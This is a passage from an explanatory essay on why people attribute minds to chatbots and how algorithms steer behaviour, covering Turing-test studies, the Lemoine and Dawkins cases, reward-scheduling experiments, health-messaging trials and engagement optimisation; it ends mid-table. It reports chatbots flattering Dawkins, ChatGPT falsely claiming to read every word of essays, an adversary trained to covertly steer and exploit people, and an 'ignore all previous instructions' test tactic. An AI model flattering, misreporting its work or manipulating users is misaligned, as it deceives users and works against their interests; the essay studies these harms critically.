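| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
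| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than the real person, to be the human in nearly three out of four games. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Much of ELIZA's 23% could come from careless guessing rather than the Eliza effect. If 46% of the verdicts were random guesses and the rest were correct, ELIZA would score 23%. Some of its score may even come from the opposite of the Eliza effect, with judges underestimating the program, at least compared with other programs they knew. In the 2023 test, ELIZA scored 22%, ahead of the best version of GPT-3.5 at 20%, and some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern AI and must be an uncooperative human.

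Jones and Bergen also found that the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. The interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as a typing error. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either.

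Longer conversations made ELIZA easier to identify as a machine, but not the language models. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants from Prolific. GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Weizenbaum had expected the illusion to break once speakers ran out of excuses for odd replies. That seems right for ELIZA, but the newer models give speakers fewer odd replies to excuse.

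Judges can also rely on cues that have stopped working. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, which they expected to fail because models see much less Finnish than English in training. They scored the 36 judges as follows, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

score = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The judges' final verdicts were correct 17 times, incorrect 16 times and undecided three times, which gives a score of (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because it did not differ significantly from zero. A small study meets that criterion easily, and these data are compatible with judges who are right twice as often as they are wrong. The judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were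 right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games of this kind, where the impostors were human.

Voices have been harder to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that judges accepted human speakers as human 86.7% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, compared with 37.8% and 36.6% for the best speech system. Several of the systems, including GPT-4o, were already old by 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

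### Lemoine and Dawkins

The two best-known recent cases involve people who knew they were talking to software. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language, said publicly that the model was sentient. As evidence he released an interview, which he and a collaborator had assembled from several sessions. In it the model described itself as a person and wrote that it was afraid of being turned off. Google rejected the claim, put him on leave and later dismissed him.

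Lemoine's questions weaken his evidence. He told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine told her that the model was giving her the answer she wanted, but if so, it may have been doing the same for him.

Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's Claude four years later. His *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (2026) describes nearly two days of conversation with a Claude he named Claudia. It wrote sonnets about the Forth Bridge in several styles and discussed his unfinished novel so subtly that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He writes that he totally forgets these systems are machines. When he suspects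 Claudia is not conscious, he keeps quiet for fear of hurting its feelings.

Dawkins starts from a loose version of the Turing test, in which the longer and more searching the interrogation, the more confident we should be that whatever passes it is conscious. He thinks Claude passes, so he asks what more could possibly be needed. But in a proper test, a judge compares answers from a hidden machine and a hidden person to decide which is which. Dawkins knew he was talking to a machine and could compare its answers only with his own sense of how a clever friend talks. In any case, a machine can pass by imitating human speech well, and whether such imitation requires consciousness is the point in dispute.

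Dawkins (2026) notes in a footnote to *When Claudia met Claudius* that language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. To check for this source of error, he asked one new Claude to agree that Donald Trump was the worst American president and another to agree that he was the best. Both declined to take sides and listed opinions for and against, which is decent evidence that neither simply echoed the question.

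The experiment does not rule out sycophancy in Dawkins's long conversations. He told Claudia, and a second Claude he called Claudius, about the experiment. He had also compared Claude's trained caution to a cabinet minister toeing the party line, which gave them a strong hint about which view he would prefer. In letters that they then exchanged through him, both condemned the balanced answers as cowardice and praised Dawkins for teaching them honesty. Claudia had earlier called one of his questions "possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone has ever asked" about its existence. Dawkins also recorded that Claudius tried for hours to diagnose a broken hearing aid that a specialist fixed at once, and that both Claudes kept wishing him good night in the morning.

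Critics quickly cited the Eliza effect, Quillette (2026) reports. The Skeptic's *Richard Dawkins and AI* (2026) objects more specifically that people write about their inner lives with curiosity and doubt, so a model trained on their writing will produce such text whether or not it experiences anything. Claude's careful statement that it did not know what its inner life was, or whether it had one, would be expected either way.

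In *Look What You Made Me Do*, Mishra (2026) was alarmed that such a famous sceptic could be charmed. One man's experience cannot show that expertise gives no protection, but Jones and Bergen found similar evidence for the narrower task of spotting a machine. Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots often were not consistently more accurate.

### Politeness to computers

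In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford began testing whether people apply social rules to machines that they do not believe are people. In their best-known experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the teaching on the same computer, others on a second computer or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it higher marks, much as people rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks them directly. When asked, participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

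Other experiments also tested a finding about how people treat each other by replacing one of the people with a computer. People did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. They rated a tutoring program with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships than one with a male voice. Youngme Moon had a computer reveal things about itself before it asked participants intimate questions. Participants who later saw products on the same computer were more inclined to buy them than those who saw them on a different one.

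In 2000 Nass and Moon argued that these responses are "mindless", a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A few cues, such as words on a screen and turn-taking, trigger a familiar social script, and people follow it without attending to the facts that make it inappropriate. On this account, they can do this without believing anything false about the computer. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation because their participants agreed that computers are not human and should not be treated as such. If they were right, reminding users that a chatbot is not human gives them no new information.

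In a 2010 experiment, Eun-Ju Lee found that people were more attracted to a computer that flattered them than to one that made generic comments. The flattery also made them more suspicious of the computer's claims and more likely to dismiss its answers, but the suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. People seem to like a flattering computer without effort, but to doubt it only when they have attention to spare. Many people use chatbots when they are tired or busy with something else, so they may enjoy the praise without discounting it.

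Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original study in 2023 as directly as possible, and people no longer treated a desktop computer as they would a person. She suggests that the effect may hold only for new technology, because people who have grown up with computers have learned how to deal with them as computers and do not need to apply the habits of human conversation. Alternatively, the original effect may have been weaker than it looked, since experiments of that period often used few participants. A single failed replication cannot show which explanation is correct.

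The failure weakens any claim that people respond socially to every machine that prints words. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, which answer in fluent sentences, remember what the user wrote and refer to themselves as "I". If novelty was the cause, though, social responses to chatbots should also weaken as people get used to them. Researchers could check this by repeating the politeness experiment with the same chatbot every few years.

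### Knowledge of people, prediction and company

Nass's account does not explain why some people talk to a machine as they would to a friend and others do not. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that make anthropomorphism more or less likely.

The first reason is that knowledge about humans comes readily to mind. People know what it is like to be a person and have no such knowledge of any machine, so they use themselves as the model unless they have a better one. A humanlike cue makes this more likely, and language is a very strong one. Capraro (2026) argues in *LLMorphism* that for most of history nearly everything that could hold an open-ended conversation was human, so people could reliably infer a mind from fluent language until machines could produce it too.

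The second factor is the need to predict and explain. People can make something puzzling more manageable by attributing intentions to it. Waytz and colleagues later found that people credited gadgets with more of a mind when the gadgets behaved unpredictably, and that people whose computers often malfunctioned were more likely to say the machines had minds of their own. Chatbots give varied answers to the same question, and hardly any user can predict the next reply from how the software works. Users can often predict it better by assuming that the chatbot is trying to please them than by relying on what they know about the software.

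The third reason is the need for company. Epley and his colleagues found that lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. They also used a film clip to make some participants feel lonely, and those participants described their pets in more human terms. This shows that loneliness can cause anthropomorphism, at least briefly.

These factors explain when people see a mind in something, whether or not it has one. They apply to dogs, which have feelings, as well as to chatbots. The first factor also implies that people with more experience of a machine should understand it better and so anthropomorphise it less. Heyselaar's result for desktop computers fits this, but surveys about chatbots suggest the opposite.

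### Cues in the output and in descriptions of it

Companies can choose how a chatbot talks, although they cannot change how lonely its users are before they open the app. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted the human-like features of ChatGPT's replies into seventeen kinds, using 2,000 replies from a public collection and others they obtained with 100 prompts of their own. The kinds include first-person statements, apologies, claims to have thought about something and expressions of sympathy. The phrase "As an AI language model, I can understand that" also counts as human-like, because it claims understanding in the first person despite the disclaimer.

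They also found that direct questions about inner states often triggered a denial that the model had feelings, while role play and indirect questions avoided this denial. So the same system can claim feelings or deny them, depending on how a user asks. A denial is no better evidence of what is going on inside the system than a claim, since developers train their models in how to answer such questions.

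The taxonomy does not show which features affect people. Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested two of them in 2024 with 2,165 American adults, who saw answers from what looked like a language model. Some participants got the answers with a voice and others got only text. The system called itself either "I" or "the system". The voice made people see the system as more human and rate its information as more accurate. The word "I" had a narrower effect, raising trust in only one of the contexts tested, though Turkle's complaint about programs that say "I" may well be justified on grounds of honesty.

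Claims to feel something are more clearly linked to judgements about consciousness. In 2025 Korean researchers asked 123 people to judge 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. The model seemed more conscious to participants in passages where it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions, and less so in passages that displayed a lot of knowledge. The researchers did not write matched versions of each passage, so other differences between passages may have contributed. Dawkins's essays show a similar pattern. Claude's encyclopaedic digressions irritated him, and he told it that they gave it away as a machine. Its doubt about its own inner life impressed him. He was also struck when he told Claudia that he could not sleep and it replied "I am glad", meaning that it was glad he had come back.

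The way other people write about AI seems to matter less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version described the systems in human terms, such as how models "think" and make decisions, and the other described their mechanisms in neutral terms. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans may lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. Among 815 people, the wording made little or no difference to the answers. Another group read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views did shift, so the questions could detect a change.

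This result appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' companion video, which raised people's ratings of the models' emotional capacities. But the video presented language models in a different role, while Hou and colleagues kept the content the same and changed only the wording. They also asked about policy and risk, not about whether a model can feel. A reader might come to think that a recommendation system "wants" things without changing their opinion on who should pay when it causes harm. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could still build up through repeated exposure.

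### How many people think chatbots are conscious

Estimates of how many people attribute consciousness to chatbots vary with the question. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100, and 67% chose something above the lowest point. In the survey that Colombatto, Birch and Fleming ran a year later, 57% did. These percentages include both people who think the chance is tiny and people who are convinced. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked American adults in 2023 whether any AI systems were already sentient, and about one in five thought so.

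The lower figure is a better guide to how many people hold the belief, and the higher ones to how many will not rule it out, which is a reasonable position when scientists are divided. In the 2023 ChatGPT survey, people who used the program more often gave higher ratings, but a single survey cannot show whether the use or the belief came first, or whether belief changes over, say, a month of chatting.

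### Is it still a mistake to credit a model with understanding?

When Hofstadter defined the Eliza effect, he could point to programs that plainly understood nothing. It is harder to judge whether current models understand anything. Some researchers still regard claims that they do as examples of the Eliza effect, while others think it is now wrong to deny that these models understand.

The best argument that responding to software as to a person is still a mistake is that a system can learn to use words without connecting them to what they refer to. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can answer in place of one of them. Then the other islander, attacked by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give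 useful advice, because it has never encountered a stick or a bear and nothing in the patterns connects the words to the objects. Capraro makes the general point that similar output does not imply similar processes, and ELIZA shows that good output can mislead people about the process behind it. Human speech comes from a body with needs, memories and obligations, while a model's output comes from statistical regularities in text.

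The strongest reply uses Weizenbaum's own standard, the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears. ELIZA could not do this, but current models routinely do, even on hard questions that nobody had written down before. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Cameron Jones's co-author Benjamin Bergen, who takes it as known that AI answers many questions faster and more accurately than people. Nobody can inspect another mind, so people also credit one another with understanding because of what they say and do. Turing called this a polite convention, and Haggstrom returns to it when discussing Dawkins in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*.

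Knowing that a model learned by predicting text does not settle the matter either. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. When they altered that representation, the moves it predicted changed to fit the altered board. So a system can learn something about the world behind a string of symbols from the string alone, contrary to what the octopus argument assumes, at least when that world is as small as a game board.

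Stone and Stojnić separate the meaning of a sentence from the mind of whoever produces it. On their view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when a chatbot prints it, because meaning depends on the conventions of English and the chatbot does not need to intend anything. A user can therefore take a chatbot's sentence to be true or false without making a mistake about minds. Many philosophers think an intention is required, and some who side with ordinary users want to revise the theory of language to accommodate machines. Stone and Stojnić think no revision is needed. Their view also explains why ChatGPT's assurance to Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays was false rather than meaningless.

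If understanding means being able to draw correct conclusions about a subject, then current models understand a great deal, and it is no longer an error to say so. It is much harder to establish whether they feel anything. Dawkins could check whether Claude had understood his novel by asking about a scene it had not yet mentioned, but he had no comparable way to check whether it was glad that he could not sleep.

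## Whether an algorithm can steer choices by scheduling rewards

In the most direct experiments on whether a program can steer people, participants press one of two buttons and a program decides when a press earns a cent. The program has none of the features that make a chatbot resemble a person, and it makes no difference whether anyone thinks it has a mind. If the timing of rewards still changes behaviour, a system can influence its users without the Eliza effect, although the effect might strengthen the influence.

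### The Choice Engineering Competition

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to compete at steering people's choices by scheduling rewards. Each participant would choose between two options 100 times, learning after each choice whether it had earned a reward but not whether the other option would have. Every entry had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so neither was better overall. Entrants controlled only when those rewards were available, and the winner would be whoever got participants to choose a target option most often. Entries in the static track fixed the whole schedule in advance, while those in the dynamic track could adjust it after each choice.

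The equal budgets rule out rewarding the target every time and the other option never. Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to running a seminar with guest lecturers. The organiser can't make every lecture interesting, but can schedule the good ones so that students keep coming.

The number of possible static schedules is the number of ways to place 25 rewards among 100 trials, squared because there are two options:

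(100 choose 25)² ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁶

Nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of these on real people. An entrant could instead use a rule of thumb, such as putting the target's rewards first because first impressions count. Dan and Loewenstein call this choice architecture, the economist Richard Thaler's term for nudging people without changing what their options are worth. Or an entrant could have a computer search for the schedule that works best on a mathematical model of how people learn. They call this choice engineering.

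One popular model, Q-learning, keeps an expected value for each option, updates it much as the delta rule does, and chooses the option with the higher value more often. A small example shows why the timing of rewards matters. Suppose the learner has a learning rate of 0.2 and starts by expecting 0.25 from each option, which is the true average. It tries the target three times and gets a reward, nothing and another reward, which moves that expectation to 0.40, 0.32 and then 0.456. It tries the other option twice without reward, so that expectation falls to 0.20 and then 0.16. The learner now expects almost three times as much from the target, although both options will give 25 rewards in total. Because it now chooses the other option less often, it rarely sees the evidence that would correct this error.

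In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a Q-learner chose the target 55% of the time under the rule of thumb and 64% under a schedule optimised for Q-learning. When a program adjusted the rewards after every choice, the figure was 70%. A static schedule optimised for a different model of learning reached 53%, so optimising for the wrong model can work less well than following a rule of thumb. The competition would test how well any of these methods worked on people.

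### A pattern that breaks when people stray

The most successful entry used no mathematical model of learning. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, started from the idea that people like to find and follow a regular pattern and dislike seeing it break. Their program rewards presses on the target side in a simple sequence that changes every so often:

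| Trials | Which presses on the target side pay |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second |
| 12–25 | Every third |
| 26–40 | Every fourth |
| 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 81–100 | Every third |

A participant who keeps pressing the target button can soon notice that every second press earns a reward. The program then moves to rewarding every third press, giving them a new pattern to find and confirm. If they try the other button, the sequence stops and begins again only once they have committed to the target button. After ten presses in a row without a reward, the program offers an easier version of the pattern to draw them back in.

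The program also has to assign 25 rewards to the other side. It places them on trials when a target reward is due, because a participant who has worked out the pattern will probably press the target button then and never see them. It leaves any others for the final trials. Someone who occasionally tests the other side therefore tends to find nothing, concludes that the target is better, and tests less often.

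The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each to one entry. The 262 who faced either of two nearly identical versions of this program chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. Both versions beat the leading static schedule by about five percentage points. The average was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split, a measure of effect size called Cohen's d. One standard deviation was about 17 percentage points, so the program's effect varied a good deal from person to person.

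That is a very large effect for this kind of research. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at only 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But this comparison makes the program look more impressive than it should, because nudges usually have to overcome existing preferences about things like food or money, and hardly anyone cares which of two buttons they press.

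Following the pattern cost the participants a little money. They earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by pressing at random, while people who faced the other entries earned about 29 or 30. Among those who faced the winning program, people who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards and the rest earned 24.6. Each reward paid only one cent, on top of a fixed fee of 40 cents, but the participants' task was to earn as much as they could, and the program led them away from that goal without their knowing it.

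### Regular rewards and unpredictable ones

This result complicates the popular claim that unpredictable rewards get people hooked, because within each stage the program used a fixed ratio, not the variable ratio that textbooks associate with gambling.

The claim about unpredictability could still be right about gambling, where the question is how fast and how long people keep playing. The competition measured only which button people preferred while the rewards continued. It didn't test whether the preference lasted after the rewards stopped, so it doesn't establish conditioning in the sense of a lasting change either.

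It is also unclear how much of the preference came from the pattern itself. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from reward may be incomplete, because people seemed to value regularity for its own sake. But the program hid so many of the other side's rewards that participants received less per press there on average. A simple learner that did not detect any pattern would also have come to prefer the target. A better test would compare two programs that hide the other side's rewards equally well but differ in whether the target's rewards follow a regular sequence.

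If the pattern did attract people, they may have enjoyed making a correct prediction, felt more in control, or wanted to avoid uncertainty. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart, because they didn't ask participants how much control they felt or whether they could describe the sequence.

The competition also left open whether mathematical models beat intuition. Dan and Loewenstein later analysed the results with Ori Plonsky, a researcher at the Technion in Israel. Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), a model Plonsky had designed with Ido Erev. The model combines several tendencies in people's choices instead of relying on a single rule for updating values. Its schedule clearly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition alone. Hebrew University's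 *Beyond intuition* presents this as evidence that mathematical models can influence decisions more effectively than psychological intuition.

That conclusion seems to hold only for schedules fixed in advance. The regularity program in the dynamic track was based on an intuition about people, and it beat every other entry in both tracks. A program that can react to each choice may not need such an accurate model, because it can adjust when a participant does something unexpected. CATIE's success does suggest that people don't behave much like Q-learners. In the 2019 simulations, the schedule optimised for CATIE did worst on a Q-learner, but a CATIE schedule then won the static track with real people.

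### An adversary trained on a model of people

A designer with enough records of people's behaviour may not need a theory of what attracts them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed a general method that uses such records to learn how to steer people, and tested it first on the competition's two-button task.

In the first stage they trained a small neural network to imitate people. It was given, trial by trial, the choices and rewards of 484 people who had played the game under ordinary schedules, and it learned to predict each next choice. Training adjusted the network to make the following sum as small as possible:

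L = −Σ log π

Here π is the probability the network assigned to the choice a person made, and the sum covers all trials and people. If the network assigned that choice a probability of 0.9, the trial adds about 0.1 to L. If it assigned only 0.1, the trial adds 2.3, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

In the second stage they froze the imitation and trained another program, the adversary, to play against it. They used the imitation because real people would not complete the hundreds of thousands of training steps the adversary needed to learn by trial and error. On each trial the adversary could put a reward on the target, on the other option, on both or on neither, within the same budget of 25 rewards for each option. It scored a point whenever the imitation chose the target.

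Dezfouli and colleagues then tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time. The imitation had chosen it 76% of the time, so the adversary was only slightly less effective on people.

Nobody had programmed a strategy into the adversary. In simulations, it usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player had settled there, the adversary rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly weakened the player's preference. Meanwhile, it used up the other option's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that option. If the player did choose it, the adversary briefly gave more rewards on the target. One player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other option, so the adversary placed a reward on that option immediately after each such try, when the player had just gone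 back to the target.

These tactics overlap with the regularity program's, especially in hiding rewards, and the two methods produced almost the same result. Since Dezfouli and colleagues did not design the adversary to create a pattern, a designer can probably reach 70% without one. The adversary needed a good model of its opponent, however. The version trained for people got only 55% from a Q-learner, and the version trained for Q-learning got 58% from the network that imitated people.

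The same method worked in two other tasks. In one, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and had no information about how a particular person was responding. People made 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The other task, a trust game, is closer to a relationship. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the partner and make as much money as possible. It returned a lot in the early rounds, which led people to trust it with more. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. They trained another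 adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it reduced the gap. The method can therefore serve fair aims as well as selfish ones, depending on what the designer rewards the program for.

George, Iyer and colleagues write in *Attractor Inversion* that no practical method exists for detecting whether a service is using its reward schedule to steer people covertly. They propose fitting a very small network to each user's recorded choices and checking whether the network's behaviour drifts outside the normal range. Applying this method to the two-button task, they found that the adversary had changed how people responded to unrewarded presses but not to rewarded ones. This fits a tactic of rewarding people often at first and then only occasionally, which could teach them to tolerate unrewarded presses. The researchers also classed 36% of people as resistant.

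An outside auditor would first have to obtain the records, which companies usually keep private. Drift in users' habits would not prove intent, because habits also change when a product improves or users' needs change.

### From two buttons to a chatbot

Several features of these experiments make people easier to steer than they would be elsewhere. The two options were equally good, a wrong choice cost at most a cent, and the session lasted only 100 choices. Participants had to keep playing to earn the bonus, whereas a chatbot user can close the app, call a friend or go for a walk. The program also controlled every reward in the game, but a chatbot controls only its own replies, and its users get attention and approval from other people too.

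In one respect, though, the experiments made steering harder. The rules required the designer to assign as much reward to the option they wanted people to avoid as to the target. A chatbot has no such constraint, so it can praise the user every time without ever rewarding them for leaving.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues treat their 70% as a lower bound, because they chose many details of the program arbitrarily and could probably improve them. That is reasonable for the button task, but the bound doesn't apply to ordinary life, where the effect could easily be much smaller. They accept that it may shrink in more complex settings.

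These experiments show that a fairly simple program can, by timing rewards, shift people's choices when they have no strong preference. None of the experiments involved a chatbot, and none shows that a commercial chatbot gives praise or affection on a schedule designed to keep people talking.

### Likes and the pace of posting

Social media offers evidence about behaviour that people chose for themselves. Critics often describe these services as Skinner boxes in which people post to earn "likes" from other users. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested this idea on more than a million posts by about 4,000 people. Half used Instagram, and the others used discussion forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

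They borrowed a theory of how fast an animal presses a lever when it can press whenever it likes. Pressing in quick succession takes effort. Waiting also has a cost, because the animal forgoes rewards it could have been earning, and this cost is higher when rewards are plentiful. In the simplest version, if τ is the time between responses, C is sensitivity to effort and R̄ is the average rate of reward, the total cost is

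C/τ + R̄τ

which is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). An animal that earns four times as much should therefore wait half as long. For small changes, a 1% rise in the reward rate should shorten the wait by about 0.5%.

People's posting followed this pattern, though less strongly. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps were 8% to 18% shorter. A 1% rise in the estimated reward rate went with gaps that were 0.34% shorter on Instagram and 0.18% to 0.41% shorter on the forums. For about 70% of Instagram users, a model that learned from likes explained the timing of posts better than one that assumed a steady personal habit.

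These records cannot show that the likes caused the posting. Someone on holiday may take better pictures, receive more likes and post more often, all because of the holiday. Lindström and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the experimenters gave each post between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, in either order. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

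This is good evidence that approval can affect how often people post, at least for a few minutes. The effect was modest, and weaker among people with more Instagram followers, who may have become used to likes. The experiment varied how much approval a post earned, but it had no equivalent of the partner birds in the yoked pigeon experiment, which would have been a group that received the same likes whether or not they posted. It therefore can't separate the effect of being rewarded for posting from the general encouragement of a friendly audience. Lindström and colleagues accept that people also post to express themselves or to develop relationships.

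The comparison with the button experiments is also incomplete, because the likes that Lindström and colleagues analysed were other users' responses to posts. No algorithm released them on a schedule like those the competition tested. If approval from real people shifts the timing of posts by 8% to 18%, a program's approval might shift it less, unless people respond to it as they would to a person's.

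### Health messages chosen by reinforcement learning

Health researchers have gone further and let an algorithm learn, over weeks or months, which messages change what people do. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that earn a higher score, which here depends on the user's behaviour.

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, DIAMANTE, in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. For 24 weeks, an algorithm chose daily text messages for one group, aiming to get them to walk more. A second group received messages chosen at random from the same collection. A control group received only a weekly question about their mood. The messages reported how far people had walked, sometimes with praise, or gave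 them reasons and encouragement to walk.

Each morning the algorithm chose the kinds of message to send and one of four times of day to send them. It used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values for how much each option will help. The algorithm draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. It usually picks an option that has worked well, but it sometimes picks one it has rarely tried, because that option's range is wide, and so it continues to learn about it. The algorithm also took account of the person's age, depression score, recent steps and previous messages.

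Aguilera and colleagues analysed 168 people and estimated these changes in daily steps:

| Group | Start | Increase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages chosen by the algorithm | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Messages chosen at random | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

The algorithm's group increased its steps by 19%, but it started lowest and ended only 46 steps above the group with random messages. Some of its gain could be a return to normal after an unusually low start. The trial also included fewer than the 276 people the researchers had aimed for.

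The algorithm's choices suggest another explanation, because its group received more messages as well as better-chosen ones. The algorithm skipped the report on walking 6% of the time, compared with about 20% in the random group, and the motivational message 9% of the time, compared with 24%. It had not learned to favour praise. It sent reports with added encouragement or criticism about as often as random selection did, and sent plain step counts and messages about the benefits of exercise more often.

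A much larger trial found a smaller effect. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 users of Google's Fitbit activity trackers to four groups. One group received no messages, and the others received messages chosen by an algorithm, at random, or by fixed rules based on a questionnaire. The analysis covered the 7,711 users who met the entry criteria and had enough data. In the first month, the algorithm's group increased their daily steps by 296 more than the group without messages. In the second month the difference was 210 steps, or about 4% of what participants had walked before the trial. The algorithm's advantage over random messages fell from 218 steps to 147, which was no longer statistically significant.

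PEARL is the better guide to what such messages can do because it was the larger trial, although it lasted only 60 days and Google ran it on its own product. Its algorithm influenced behaviour, but far less than the programs in the button task did. Walking takes time and effort, and a phone notification is easy to ignore. The people in both trials had also agreed to join a programme meant to help them, so these results may not hold for an algorithm designed to serve a company's aims against the user's.

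Health algorithms also have little data to learn from. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* that such a program may get only tens to hundreds of interactions with each person before they lose interest, whereas comparable methods in robotics use thousands. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day can exchange hundreds of messages with it in a week, which would give a learning algorithm much more data.

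## How engagement becomes a training target

A walking app learns about each person from a few messages a day, whereas a chatbot company can pool the conversations of millions of people, find out which replies keep them writing or bring them back, and change the model for everyone. To do this, the company only has to pick a measure of use and favour models that raise it, without anyone designing a reward schedule. This is called engagement optimisation.

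### From a user's reaction to the next model

Companies start by recording what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried signals such as whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, reacted with a heart or a thumb, or sent written feedback. Companies also record star ratings, requests for a different reply, conversation length and whether people come back on later days.

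The company then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these reactions. It learns from past replies, each marked 1 if the reaction followed and 0 if not. Given a conversation and a possible next reply, it might estimate a 60% chance that the user will answer. In ordinary preference training, the reward model learns instead from people who compare two replies and choose the better one.

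A company can use the predictions in two ways. It can have the chatbot write several replies and send only the one with the highest score, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. Or it can use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to write high-scoring replies.

Before release, the company usually runs an A/B test. It gives the new model to a random group of users, leaves others with the old one and compares how much each group uses its model. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in use is good evidence that the new model caused it. If the company releases the new model, its conversations provide the data for the next round.

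### An answer that prolongs the chat

If x is the conversation so far and y is a possible reply, a simple version of the score is

score(x, y) = (1 − w) × q(x, y) + w × p(x, y)

Here q is the reply's predicted quality on a scale from 0 to 1, p is the predicted probability that the user will write again, and w is the weight the company gives to engagement. Training raises the average score over many conversations. It usually includes a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because the model may otherwise produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

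Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet formula gives an error. One reply points out a missing bracket and supplies the corrected formula. Another explains that such errors have several causes and offers to go through them one by one. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Reply | q | p | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.25 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the corrected formula | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.725 | 0.550 |
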